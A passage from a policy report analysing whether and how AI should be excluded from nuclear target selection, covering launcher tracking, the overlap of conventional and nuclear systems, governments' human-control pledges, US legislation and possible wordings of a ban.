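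Those estimates would worry a Chinese planner, but they shouldn't encourage an American one, because thirty warheads of that size could devastate American cities. CSIS adds that an American strike would use up weapons needed to deter Russia, and that American aircraft might not control the skies over China. It concludes that damage limitation would remain "a very difficult mission". The model also depends on assumed chances of detecting each launcher, which are among the hardest numbers to know.

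### Satellites and countermeasures

Radar satellites can see through clouds and at night, so they would probably do much of the tracking over China or Russia. In *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald (2021) simulated constellations of these satellites and found that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 of them and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system, and that countries already have some of them. Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, reached a similar conclusion about a proposed American radar system in an older study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. But Li thought the American arsenal was so large that China's missiles might not survive.

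Gaps between satellite passes are a particular problem for tracking mobile launchers. According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, regular gaps of tens of minutes would let a launcher move tens of kilometers unseen. AI could search the next image faster and estimate which roads the launcher had taken, but it couldn't supply the missing images.

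The Cipher Brief argues that radar and optical satellites working together can defeat concealment that would fool either one alone. The American military has taken the idea seriously for years. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* carries an earlier news report of secret research on using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, though this doesn't show that the research succeeded.

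Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, which would cut the cost of MacDonald's constellation to a few tens of billions of dollars. His own figures make a tenfold drop look difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two space companies he examines. If AI made all of that free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the drop would have to come from manufacturing and parts, where he also expects savings. AI progress has repeatedly surprised skeptics, so his forecast could still prove right.

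Cheap countermeasures might still work even if satellites become cheaper. If a country with 100 launchers added 400 convincing decoys, an attacker who couldn't tell the two apart would have 500 targets. AI could help the attacker spot decoys or help the defender design better ones.

Submarines raise the same issue on a larger scale. Pimpale thinks satellites could detect them by their wakes or with lasers, and that underwater drones could then follow them. Ford says Russia and China haven't worked out how to find American submarines in the deep ocean, but he worries that AI could help them. Russian and Chinese submarines might be easier to find, because they patrol smaller, defended areas close to home. Ford doesn't think it is clear which side would gain. An attacker that found a submarine would still have to sink it before it could fire.

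### When nuclear and conventional systems overlap

A country can also appear to be starting a nuclear war when it means to fight a conventional one. Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which strategists call entanglement. The same command center may direct conventional and nuclear missiles, and the same satellite may support both. An attack on a shared system for conventional reasons can look like the first step in an attack on the other side's nuclear forces.

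Galileo gives the example of a war over Taiwan in which the United States attacks part of the command network of China's Rocket Force to stop it from firing conventional missiles. Because China's nuclear missiles partly depend on the same network, Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them. They would then have to decide whether to use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

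Ford considers this a greater danger than AI within the nuclear command system. Software trained to win a conventional war might rank a shared command center near the top of its target list because destroying it would help a great deal, while leaders trying to avoid nuclear war might want to leave it alone. Developers could add a penalty for escalation, but they would have to decide how large to make it, and Ford doubts that anyone knows how to train AI to pursue both aims well. A simpler system could keep a list of shared systems and warn officers whenever one appeared among their conventional targets, though an exclusion written too broadly might rule that out.

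Lin describes a similar case in which AI is authorized to attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. The other side might see the loss of those satellites as a threat to its nuclear forces, even though the attacker's own nuclear command used no AI.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll favored a range of weapons that would provide "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". Ambiguity can deter an opponent, who has to prepare for the worst, but an opponent who can't tell what an incoming missile carries may also respond as if it were nuclear. Correll also argued that fast conventional missiles would let the United States hit distant, urgent targets without using nuclear weapons, though that benefit depends on the opponent recognizing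 the missiles as conventional.

Attacks on nuclear command systems can also be intentional. Ford cites research showing that in the early 1980s the American military set up a unit to study how to disrupt Soviet nuclear communications in a war. He expects AI to make such attacks easier and defenders to use AI to detect them. A false alarm could persuade a government that someone was disarming it, and a missed attack could leave it unable to respond.

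A conventional attack on nuclear forces doesn't have to lead to nuclear war. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and hit about 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. By one estimate that CSIS cites, the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If China's command network were attacked in a war over Taiwan, China would have far fewer surviving nuclear weapons than Russia did, and the attacker would have a large nuclear arsenal.

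## What governments have already promised

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but none appears to have promised to keep AI out of target selection. Some promise human control over the decision to use them, while others also promise human involvement in actions "critical to informing" that decision, which could well include choosing targets.

The table lists the main international texts. Most of the wording comes from *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, and from the notes to Kimball's speech. None of the texts is a treaty, so a government that changed its mind would break a political promise but not a legal duty. The last column is a judgment based on the wording, because governments have said very little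 about how their promises apply to targeting.

| Text | Who made or endorsed it | Operative words | Does it reach target selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| Political declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | No nuclear passage | No |
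| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Same as the 2022 paper | Probably |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Command systems with AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" | Only if planning software counts as part of the command system |
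| Report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, according to an American official | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" | Unclear |

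### Deciding and informing

Suppose software picks 200 targets and groups them into an attack option, and nobody on the staff looks at the list. If the president orders the attack, a person has still decided to use nuclear weapons, so the United States would have kept the promise Biden made with Xi. But it would probably have broken the 2022 promise, because no person helped make the list the president relied on.

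If an officer approves the list before it reaches the president, the United States has arguably kept both promises, even if the officer spent only 45 seconds on each target. The next table compares four arrangements with the two promises and Kimball's proposed ban on AI in target selection.

| Who picks the targets and who orders the attack | Human control of the decision to use | Human involvement in informing it | Kimball's clause on targets |
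|---|---|---|---|
| Software picks, nobody checks, the president orders | Kept | Probably broken | Broken |
| Software proposes, an officer approves, the president orders | Kept | Arguably kept | Broken |
| People pick without AI, the president orders | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| People pick without AI, software orders | Broken | Broken | Kept |

Kimball would also forbid the arrangement in the last row, but under his separate demand that humans control any nuclear use. A ban on AI in target selection would therefore have to be added to the existing promises and could not replace them.

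The 2022 wording promises human "control and involvement", which can be read more strictly than the table suggests. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could check them is involved but doesn't have much control, so under the stricter reading this wouldn't keep the promise. The stricter reading is probably the better one, but the wording doesn't set a minimum amount of control, and a government that wanted to use the software would presumably choose the looser reading.

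The word "critical" is similarly open to argument. A government could call ranking targets routine staff work and treat only the finished option as critical. It could also argue that peacetime planners, who may work years before any crisis, are informing a plan and not a decision. This second argument is much weaker for adaptive targeting, where officers would be changing targets while a president was deciding.

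Keeping a "human in the loop" doesn't necessarily rule out AI in target selection either. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the phrase has historically meant that people check information from the command system, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. That covers warning and launch but not the staff work of choosing targets.

### The 2022 paper and the texts that followed

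France, Britain and the United States submitted their working paper on 29 July 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kimball's notes place the paper in a UN General Assembly committee, but Su and colleagues cite it as a conference document.

In a part of the paper that gets less attention, the three governments also committed themselves to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The passage doesn't mention AI, but it is relevant to adaptive targeting. If software saved 14 minutes of calculation, giving the president 14 more minutes to think would fit the promise, but firing 14 minutes sooner would not.

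The Biden administration also put the "informing and executing" wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and repeated the policy in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. Both are executive policy, which a later president can replace without congressional approval.

In February 2023 the State Department included the wording in a draft declaration on responsible military use of AI. The final version, which the United States opened to other countries that November, omitted the nuclear passage. Su and colleagues report that American consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". The United States kept the policy at home, but other countries made no promise about AI and nuclear weapons by endorsing the final declaration.

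Only the draft declaration recommended a human in the loop for all nuclear decision-making, but as late as November 2024 the Arms Control Association attributed that recommendation to the final version.

The nuclear wording appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, issued at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan. Pakistan is the important addition because it had taken no part in the 2022 paper. China attended but did not endorse the document, which is not legally binding, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. China may have objected to something other than the nuclear passage, since Xi accepted a narrower promise on the same subject two months later.

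The next summit in the series took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Kimball thinks the summits lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects, from AI safety to autonomous weapons, to deal properly with nuclear operations. If he is right about the support, even a strong statement on nuclear weapons from A Coruña would have little influence on the three countries with the largest arsenals.

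### What the United States and China have agreed

Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Su and colleagues cite the Chinese foreign ministry's account for the same commitment. The promise rests on these two accounts and not on a treaty, so it matters that they agree.

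Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement helped by reducing fears of automation, but argues that the two countries could usefully discuss more than launch decisions. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and start working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations (CNAS, 2026).

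Trump and Xi do not appear to have done either when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The incident channel might help if faulty software led one side to misread the other, but it would not limit what the software could do.

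Xi's closest public remark on the subject was that the development of AI should be "always under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the White House. He was talking about AI in general. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came closer to a promise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the following day that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report).

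Choosing a target is plausibly a military decision, so the first description would require a person to take part in it. The second is about launching an operation and would not cover target selection. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his choice of words should not be read too closely. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

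The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, but the dialogue could take it up, and it would bring together the three governments whose views on a targeting rule matter most.

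Even the name of the technology could cause trouble in those talks. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the White House using "SI" where the Chinese government used "AI" for the same September agreement. The two governments clearly meant the same thing there, but in a rule about planning software, "super intelligence" might be read to cover only the most advanced systems and not an ordinary program that labels buildings.

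### What the General Assembly asked for

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly urged nuclear weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies stating that command systems that include AI should stay under human control and oversight, and should "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

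The first point could cover target selection, but the second concerns only starting a nuclear attack. American doctrine lists planning as one of the five functions of nuclear command and control, so a government could reasonably treat its planning software as part of the command system. It could then satisfy the resolution by letting officers override the software's recommendations. By asking for oversight of AI in the command system, the resolution implicitly allows AI to be used there.

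The Assembly also asked states to "operationalize" human control by turning it into working procedures. That could be more useful than another general promise, because a published procedure might show, for example, whether officers have to look at the evidence behind a target or only at the software's summary.

General Assembly resolutions are usually recommendations, so the nuclear weapon states have no legal duty to follow this one. The Assembly can also adopt a resolution without consensus, so adoption doesn't prove that these states agree with it. The request may not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. It is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", and the Assembly may have used that term as the NPT does, to mean only the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain.

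A separate UN discussion in June 2026 dealt more directly with targeting, though mostly in conventional war. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants in Geneva considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. They reached no consensus. A binding ban on AI in nuclear targeting would need both Russia and the United States, but Russia firmly opposed any binding measure and the United States did not attend.

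Governments have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention. Planning software that waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon by that definition, but two disputes from those discussions are relevant here.

The first is about what it means to select a target. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want to treat identifying a target and selecting it as separate functions. Most other countries, including Britain, argue that selecting a target includes identifying it. Under the Indian reading, a ban on using AI to "select" nuclear targets might still allow AI to find every missile store that planners then considered, which the British reading might prohibit.

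Governments also disagree about whether the law already requires human control. Austria and Pakistan argue that the laws of war implicitly require human control and judgment over autonomous weapons. The United States considers such control and judgment useful for complying with the law, but not legally required. If it took the same view of nuclear planning, its promises of human control would remain policy, and a legal limit would require new law.

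### The Russian and American reports of 2026

Russia and the United States both restated their policies in reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. Russia's report, dated May, describes the decisive role of human judgment in the "field of nuclear weapons" as an "immutable constant" despite technological progress. That scope is broader than either of the main formulas. But "decisive" is vague, and a human role could still fit that description if software drafted the target list.

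In the American report, the government promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is close to the Biden administration's wording, so the policy has survived a change of president and party. That is modest evidence that such promises can last even when they are easy to withdraw.

In the 2022 paper, the three governments promised human control of "all actions critical to" informing a decision. The 2026 report omits those words, which could matter. The omission might broaden the promise, because officials can no longer exclude an action by calling it less than critical, or narrow it, because one person somewhere in the process could count as the human in the loop. The change may well have been ordinary editing, but someone drafting a rule would do better to start from the 2022 version,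 which at least requires a person for each critical action.

The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, so the two reports remain separate national statements. The other parties to the treaty have not adopted either as a shared standard.

Across these texts, the "informing" wording covers the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan, four of the nine nuclear-armed states. China has accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia has its own wording. None of the texts contains a specific pledge on AI and nuclear weapons from India, Israel or North Korea.

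### American law and the bills before Congress

American law is narrower than American policy. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions". This means someone must do something, such as turn a key, before the order takes effect. The passage Kimball quotes covers carrying out a decision but not "informing" it, so it does not apply to target selection.

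Congress put this statement in the annual defense act. A statement of policy in a law carries more political weight than a presidential document, and a president can't repeal it alone. But it usually doesn't create a duty that a court would enforce, and this one states a principle without banning any particular software.

The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in March 2026, would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for the "launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", according to her office's summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act*. The bill would also ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

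The summary doesn't mention nuclear targets. It also urges the armed forces to speed up their use of tested AI in several areas, including planning. This presumably means military planning in general, but a nuclear planner who wanted the software could cite it. Slotkin reasons that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the machines are. The same reasoning could apply to choosing targets, but the summary applies it only to launching nuclear weapons.

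The Senate's draft defense bill for the following year dealt with the same three subjects in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons or applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That description leaves unclear whether the human judgment condition also applies to nuclear launches. If it does, the provision is closer to a requirement for human involvement than a ban, and the Pentagon would decide how much involvement is "appropriate".

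The draft would also require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of lethal force. That could in principle affect targeting, because choosing what to attack is part of using force. But a commander can be responsible for a target list without having made it or checked it closely, since commanders already answer for their staffs' mistakes.

The nuclear provision was not yet law in early December 2026. Congress was still considering changes to the annual defense bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The House and Senate have to pass the same text, so they could change or drop the provision. If they keep it as Bloomberg Law describes it, planners could still use AI to propose every target in the war plan, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

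## How an exclusion could be worded

Kimball devotes half a sentence of his speech to a ban on AI in target selection, and doesn't say whether it would cover the existing software for matching weapons to targets, or a program that only labels satellite photographs. A planning officer would need to know this to obey the ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists, recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. Someone writing a rule also has to decide when it applies and what it permits.

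### Which software counts as AI

An exclusion could cover all planning software, all software that learns from data, or only the newest kinds. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, wants a firm distinction between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and deep learning (the technique behind language models) because their risks are so different. She counts some Cold War software for missile targeting as rule-based AI. If a court or an inspector defined AI that way, a ban on "AI-assisted software" would cover programs that planners have relied on for decades. Planners would then have to match hundreds of weapons to targets by hand, which nobody appears to want.

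A ban on software that learns from data would cover programs whose workings reviewers can't read, while still allowing the old ones. Read loosely, though, it would also cover planners' estimates of how hard a bunker is to destroy, which probably come in part from fitting a curve to test results. The rule would need to exempt formulas that a person can write out and check.

Banning only deep learning would be simpler, but the rule could soon be out of date. Saltini expects AI to lose some of its present faults and gain others that nobody can predict yet.

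Developers could evade any of these definitions by keeping the learned model separate from the program that picks the targets. Suppose a contractor trains a model on 20 years of planners' choices, uses it to derive a value for each type of target, and enters those values into the old allocation program. That program would be entirely rule-based, but its priorities would come from the model. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any score or ranking that learned software produced, whichever program uses it later.

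States would also have to agree on what "AI" means, because a ban whose parties disagree about that would achieve very little. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, lists confusion between AI and ordinary automation among the obstacles to an agreement. The five nuclear weapon states recognized by the NPT already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and the framework proposes adding AI to it.

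### Which step the rule covers

Governments disagree about whether selecting a target includes identifying it, and what an exclusion would cover depends on the answer. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at MIT, writes in a paper published with the Federation's report that machine learning already helps with much of the initial processing of American satellite images. Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, is based on those images, so he concludes that targeting "already has an element of AI embedded in it".

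If Long is right, a rule that covered identification would put the United States in violation as soon as it took effect, unless people went back to looking at every image, which is no longer practical. He also thinks this use of AI may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

This is a good reason to start the rule later, when someone decides that a known installation belongs on the target list. But a warehouse mislabeled as a missile store would already be in the database by then, so a rule that starts late needs a separate safeguard for images. As a safeguard for AI decision support in general, the Future of Life Institute suggests comparing the software's answer with a second source of input.

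Staff could also evade the rule by renaming the step. If the rule bans "selecting", software could "nominate" 200 sites for 200 weapons, and the officer who approved them all would officially have selected them. Verbs such as "propose", "rank", "add" and "remove" are harder to get around because they describe what the program does, regardless of who signs the list.

### Peace, crisis or war

It is unclear whether Kimball's clause covers options that planners revise in a crisis before any nuclear use. Unlike Kimball, Long considers planning one of the less risky uses of AI. He thinks AI would be particularly useful for adaptive planning, but warns that generating new options rapidly could cause problems for the people choosing among them.

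Long worries more about AI that can independently redesign an attack already under way. If a missile failed at launch, software could find another missile for the same target, work out which target that would leave uncovered, and assess whether the swap was worth it. A country that could do this might need fewer weapons. Long still considers this one of the riskier uses, even if the software needed the same presidential authorization as a human operator. He and Kimball would probably agree about AI's role in the middle of a nuclear war, but disagree about much of its role before one.

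A rule that takes effect only at the first nuclear use is easy to evade. Planners could have software write 50 new options the day before, and all of them would be legal even if no one had reviewed them. It may also be unclear whether the rule has taken effect, for example if a country detonates a nuclear weapon over the open ocean as a warning.

The rule could instead require that people spend at least 30 minutes checking each target against the original evidence before any AI-assisted option reaches the president. An option with 40 targets would then take 20 hours of work, or two hours for a team of ten. The team could finish in a crisis lasting days, but not during a launch under attack. This rule wouldn't require anyone to declare that a nuclear war had begun. However, reviewers in a hurry could still sign for checks they hadn't made.

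### Exceptions

Some uses of AI could make a nuclear plan safer, such as warning planners that a command center serves both conventional and nuclear forces. An exclusion could allow these uses by letting software remove targets from the list but not add any.

A rule that software may only remove targets from a list works badly if the list starts out long. If planners enter 1,000 installations and have weapons for 200, software that removes 800 has selected the other 200. Requiring a person to decide on each removal would help, as long as the person had time to think about all 800.

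Exceptions also tend to grow. Long describes how the president's book of nuclear options could gradually turn into software that gives advice. Someone might first put the same pages on a tablet, then link them to databases. Later versions could guess what the president was trying to find out, and eventually recommend courses of action with arguments for and against. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk. A rule that allowed "decision aids" without further limits would permit every step.

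To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that a tool approved for support work should need a new review, new tests and new authorization before anyone uses it for a more sensitive job. Software updates are a loophole, since an update could change a program that labels images into one that ranks them. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists restrictions on silent updates among possible ways to reduce risk. Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, held the workshop with 20 specialists.

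### Use, development or connection

Kimball would ban the use of AI-assisted software for targeting. A military could obey this ban for years while building the software, testing it in exercises and keeping it ready. In a war, when the ban would be most needed, it could turn the software on within minutes.

Banning development too would make this harder, but it would also stop researchers from comparing planning teams that use AI with teams that don't, so nobody would learn whether the ban was a good idea. Much of the software would exist anyway, because armed forces are developing it for conventional war. A ban on developing nuclear targeting software would not cover a system such as the US military's Maven, and a ban broad enough to do so would have little chance of acceptance.

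A third wording could ban connections between AI and nuclear systems. Kimball and the Future of Life Institute both want the launch command physically disconnected from AI that supports warning and decision-making. Neither applies the idea to target lists, but a rule could forbid any data link between machine-learning software and the network that stores the nuclear plan.

Engineers can design for such a rule, which is an advantage over vaguer ones. An officer could still read a ranked list on one system and type it into another, but entering 200 targets at one minute each would take more than three hours. That delay would matter little in peacetime, but it would prevent many of the fastest changes in a war.

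### What other proposals would ban

Of five prominent non-governmental proposals from 2025 and 2026, only Kimball's would ban AI from target selection outright. The others are the Future of Life Institute's framework, Saltini's brief, the Pugwash workshop's proposal and *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, where Kimball spoke.

| Proposal | Main limit | AI in target selection |
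|---|---|---|
| Kimball | No AI-assisted software for war plan targets, or for adaptive targeting after nuclear use | Banned |
| Future of Life Institute | AI only as decision support, under human control | Mostly allowed |
| Saltini | No AI whose failure could be catastrophic | Depends on the system |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | No automated final decision to launch, and a treaty against "reckless integration" | Unclear |
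| Pugwash | No final decision by AI, and separate rules for the most dangerous uses | Not banned |

The Future of Life Institute's framework followed three years of talks among experts from the five nuclear weapon states. It accepts AI "only as a decision support tool", which includes software that proposes targets for people to approve. It also says that nobody should target civilian populations, cultural centers or non-military infrastructure, a rule that limits target selection by both people and software.

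Under another clause in the framework, states would promise not to develop, deploy or use AI in NC3 systems with the intent to harm other parties' nuclear capabilities. Aiming a weapon at a missile silo is meant to harm a nuclear capability, so, read literally, the clause would ban AI from counterforce targeting if planning software counts as part of NC3. The clause was probably meant more narrowly, since the examples listed under it are mostly about corrupted data, cyberattacks and automated first strikes.

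Pugwash is also particularly concerned about AI that could "enable counterforce strategies." A ban on using AI to select an opponent's nuclear forces as targets would directly address the fear of a first strike. It would be narrower than Kimball's clause and perhaps easier to accept, but planners could evade it by listing a missile base as an ordinary military target.

Saltini sets a threshold instead of naming banned uses. She writes that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". She would judge each use by the technology's strengths and faults, the job it does, and the human control and backup systems around it. A tool with several independent checks might meet the threshold in peacetime but probably not in a war. This approach can adapt as the technology changes. But no check is perfect, so the threshold could be read strictly enough to ban almost any AI in targeting,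 or loosely enough to approve the same software.

The Nobel laureates' declaration, issued two days after Kimball's speech, is the least specific and doesn't mention target selection. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people took part in the assembly that issued it, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So large a group was unlikely to agree on technical details, so the omission isn't evidence that they rejected Kimball's clause. The phrase "reckless integration" is a problem because no government considers its own software reckless. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" that governments must turn into rules.

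The Pugwash report is not a consensus text, but it raises Kimball's main concern, that a person who approves a recommendation may have only nominal control if AI has already framed the options. It says decision-makers should understand the system, be able to challenge it, have independent assessments, and have the time and authority to say no. A well-run staff could meet all of these conditions in peacetime planning but might meet none after nuclear use, in which case the conditions could have much the same effect as a ban.

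### Four wordings and six uses

The table below applies four possible rules to six uses of AI or older software. The launch rule requires a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The informing rule is the 2022 promise to maintain human control and involvement in informing that decision. The wartime rule bans AI-made attack options once a nuclear war has begun.

| Use | Launch rule | Informing rule | Kimball's clause | Wartime rule |
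|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based weapon allocation | Allowed | Allowed if people check it | Unclear | Unclear during a nuclear war |
| Image recognition that feeds the target list | Allowed | Allowed if people check it | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Summaries of target files | Allowed | Allowed if people check them | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Draft options in peacetime | Allowed | Allowed if people check them | Banned if AI picks the targets | Allowed |
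| New options after first nuclear use | Allowed | Unclear | Banned if AI picks the targets | Banned |
| Civilian harm estimates for a human-made option | Allowed | Allowed if people check them | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The launch rule allows everything in the table, so it does not restrict targeting. The informing rule depends on how well people check, so it is unclear whether it allows new options after first use.

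Kimball's clause is clear about the uses he most wanted to stop and vague about the rest. Whether it covers allocation depends on what counts as AI, and whether it covers image recognition depends on whether finding a target is part of selecting it. Summaries are harder to classify, because a language model that shortens a file hasn't selected a target, but planners who read only the summary are choosing based on what the model left in. Even the two bans have a gap, because software could sort human-chosen targets into attack options without selecting any itself.

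Kimball's clause could allow or prohibit an AI estimate of civilian harm, depending on how planners use it. AI has no part in choosing the targets if planners only report the number to the president, but it arguably does if they drop a target because the number is high.

The wartime rule bans the most dangerous use and little else. Image software could keep running throughout the war, so options that people wrote by hand might still be based on its mistakes. For the rule to work, planners would also need regular practice drafting options without AI. Otherwise, a staff that had used AI in every exercise would have to work without it for the first time during a nuclear war.

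A longer version of Kimball's clause could settle most of the unclear cases. For example:

> Software that learns from data may not propose, rank, add or remove nuclear targets, or assemble attack options, in peace, crisis or war. It may label images if an analyst uses another source to check each label that enters a target file. It may summarize a target file if planners also read the evidence. It may estimate the effects of an attack option that people have assembled.

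This wording allows rule-based allocation and bans AI-generated options at any time. It also allows a program to warn that a target is close to a hospital, because a warning leaves the decision to the planners. The other uses are legal under certain conditions.

The rule's last sentence still leaves a loophole. Planners could write a simple program that produced 500 versions of an option, run the harm estimate on each, and keep the version with the lowest number. People would have "made" the option in a sense, but the estimate would have determined which version they kept. The rule could limit the number of versions, although any limit would be arbitrary and would also prevent some useful comparisons.

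### Directives, laws, pledges and treaties

The same words would have different force in a military order and in a treaty.

| Form | Who makes it | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Military directive | The president, the defense secretary or a commander | The same official or a successor issues another one |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress changes it, subject to a veto, or it expires |
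| Contract terms | An AI company and the Pentagon | They renegotiate, or the Pentagon changes supplier |
| Parallel pledges | Each government separately | Any government announces a different policy |
| Treaty | The governments that join | The parties amend it, it expires, or a party withdraws |

A directive is the quickest option and can be the most precise, because it can name classified programs. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them easily. A secret directive also does not reassure China or Russia. But if the main aim is to keep American planners from making mistakes, a directive could achieve much of that.

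A statute is harder to undo. The Federation suggests that Congress support limits on AI through oversight, reporting requirements and the annual defense bill. Congress could, for instance, refuse to fund learned target ranking in the new Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System. Such spending limits often last only a year, so Congress would have to keep renewing them. Lawmakers might also let the president waive the rule in an emergency, which would leave adaptive targeting effectively unrestricted.

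Parallel pledges need no ratification. The Future of Life Institute favors a joint political declaration by the five nuclear weapon states, possibly endorsed by the UN Security Council. A joint declaration would be more visible than five separate statements, though any of the five could still go back on it.

The Nobel laureates want a treaty, which would bind later governments more firmly, although states can also leave treaties or let them expire. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Pugwash doubts that a single treaty would be enough for a technology that private companies develop for many purposes. It expects a mix of binding bans, political commitments and voluntary standards.

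An international text could also offend countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. Saltini reports, citing unnamed American officials, that the United States dropped the nuclear passage from its 2023 declaration partly because some new signatories feared it would seem to legitimize nuclear weapons. A rule about how nuclear targets should be chosen might offend them even more. The 2024 Seoul summit addressed the problem by adding that its text was "without prejudice" to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and a targeting rule could include the same phrase.

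### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies could write limits into their contracts without waiting for governments to act. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such limits on military use of Claude, neither of which concerned nuclear weapons.

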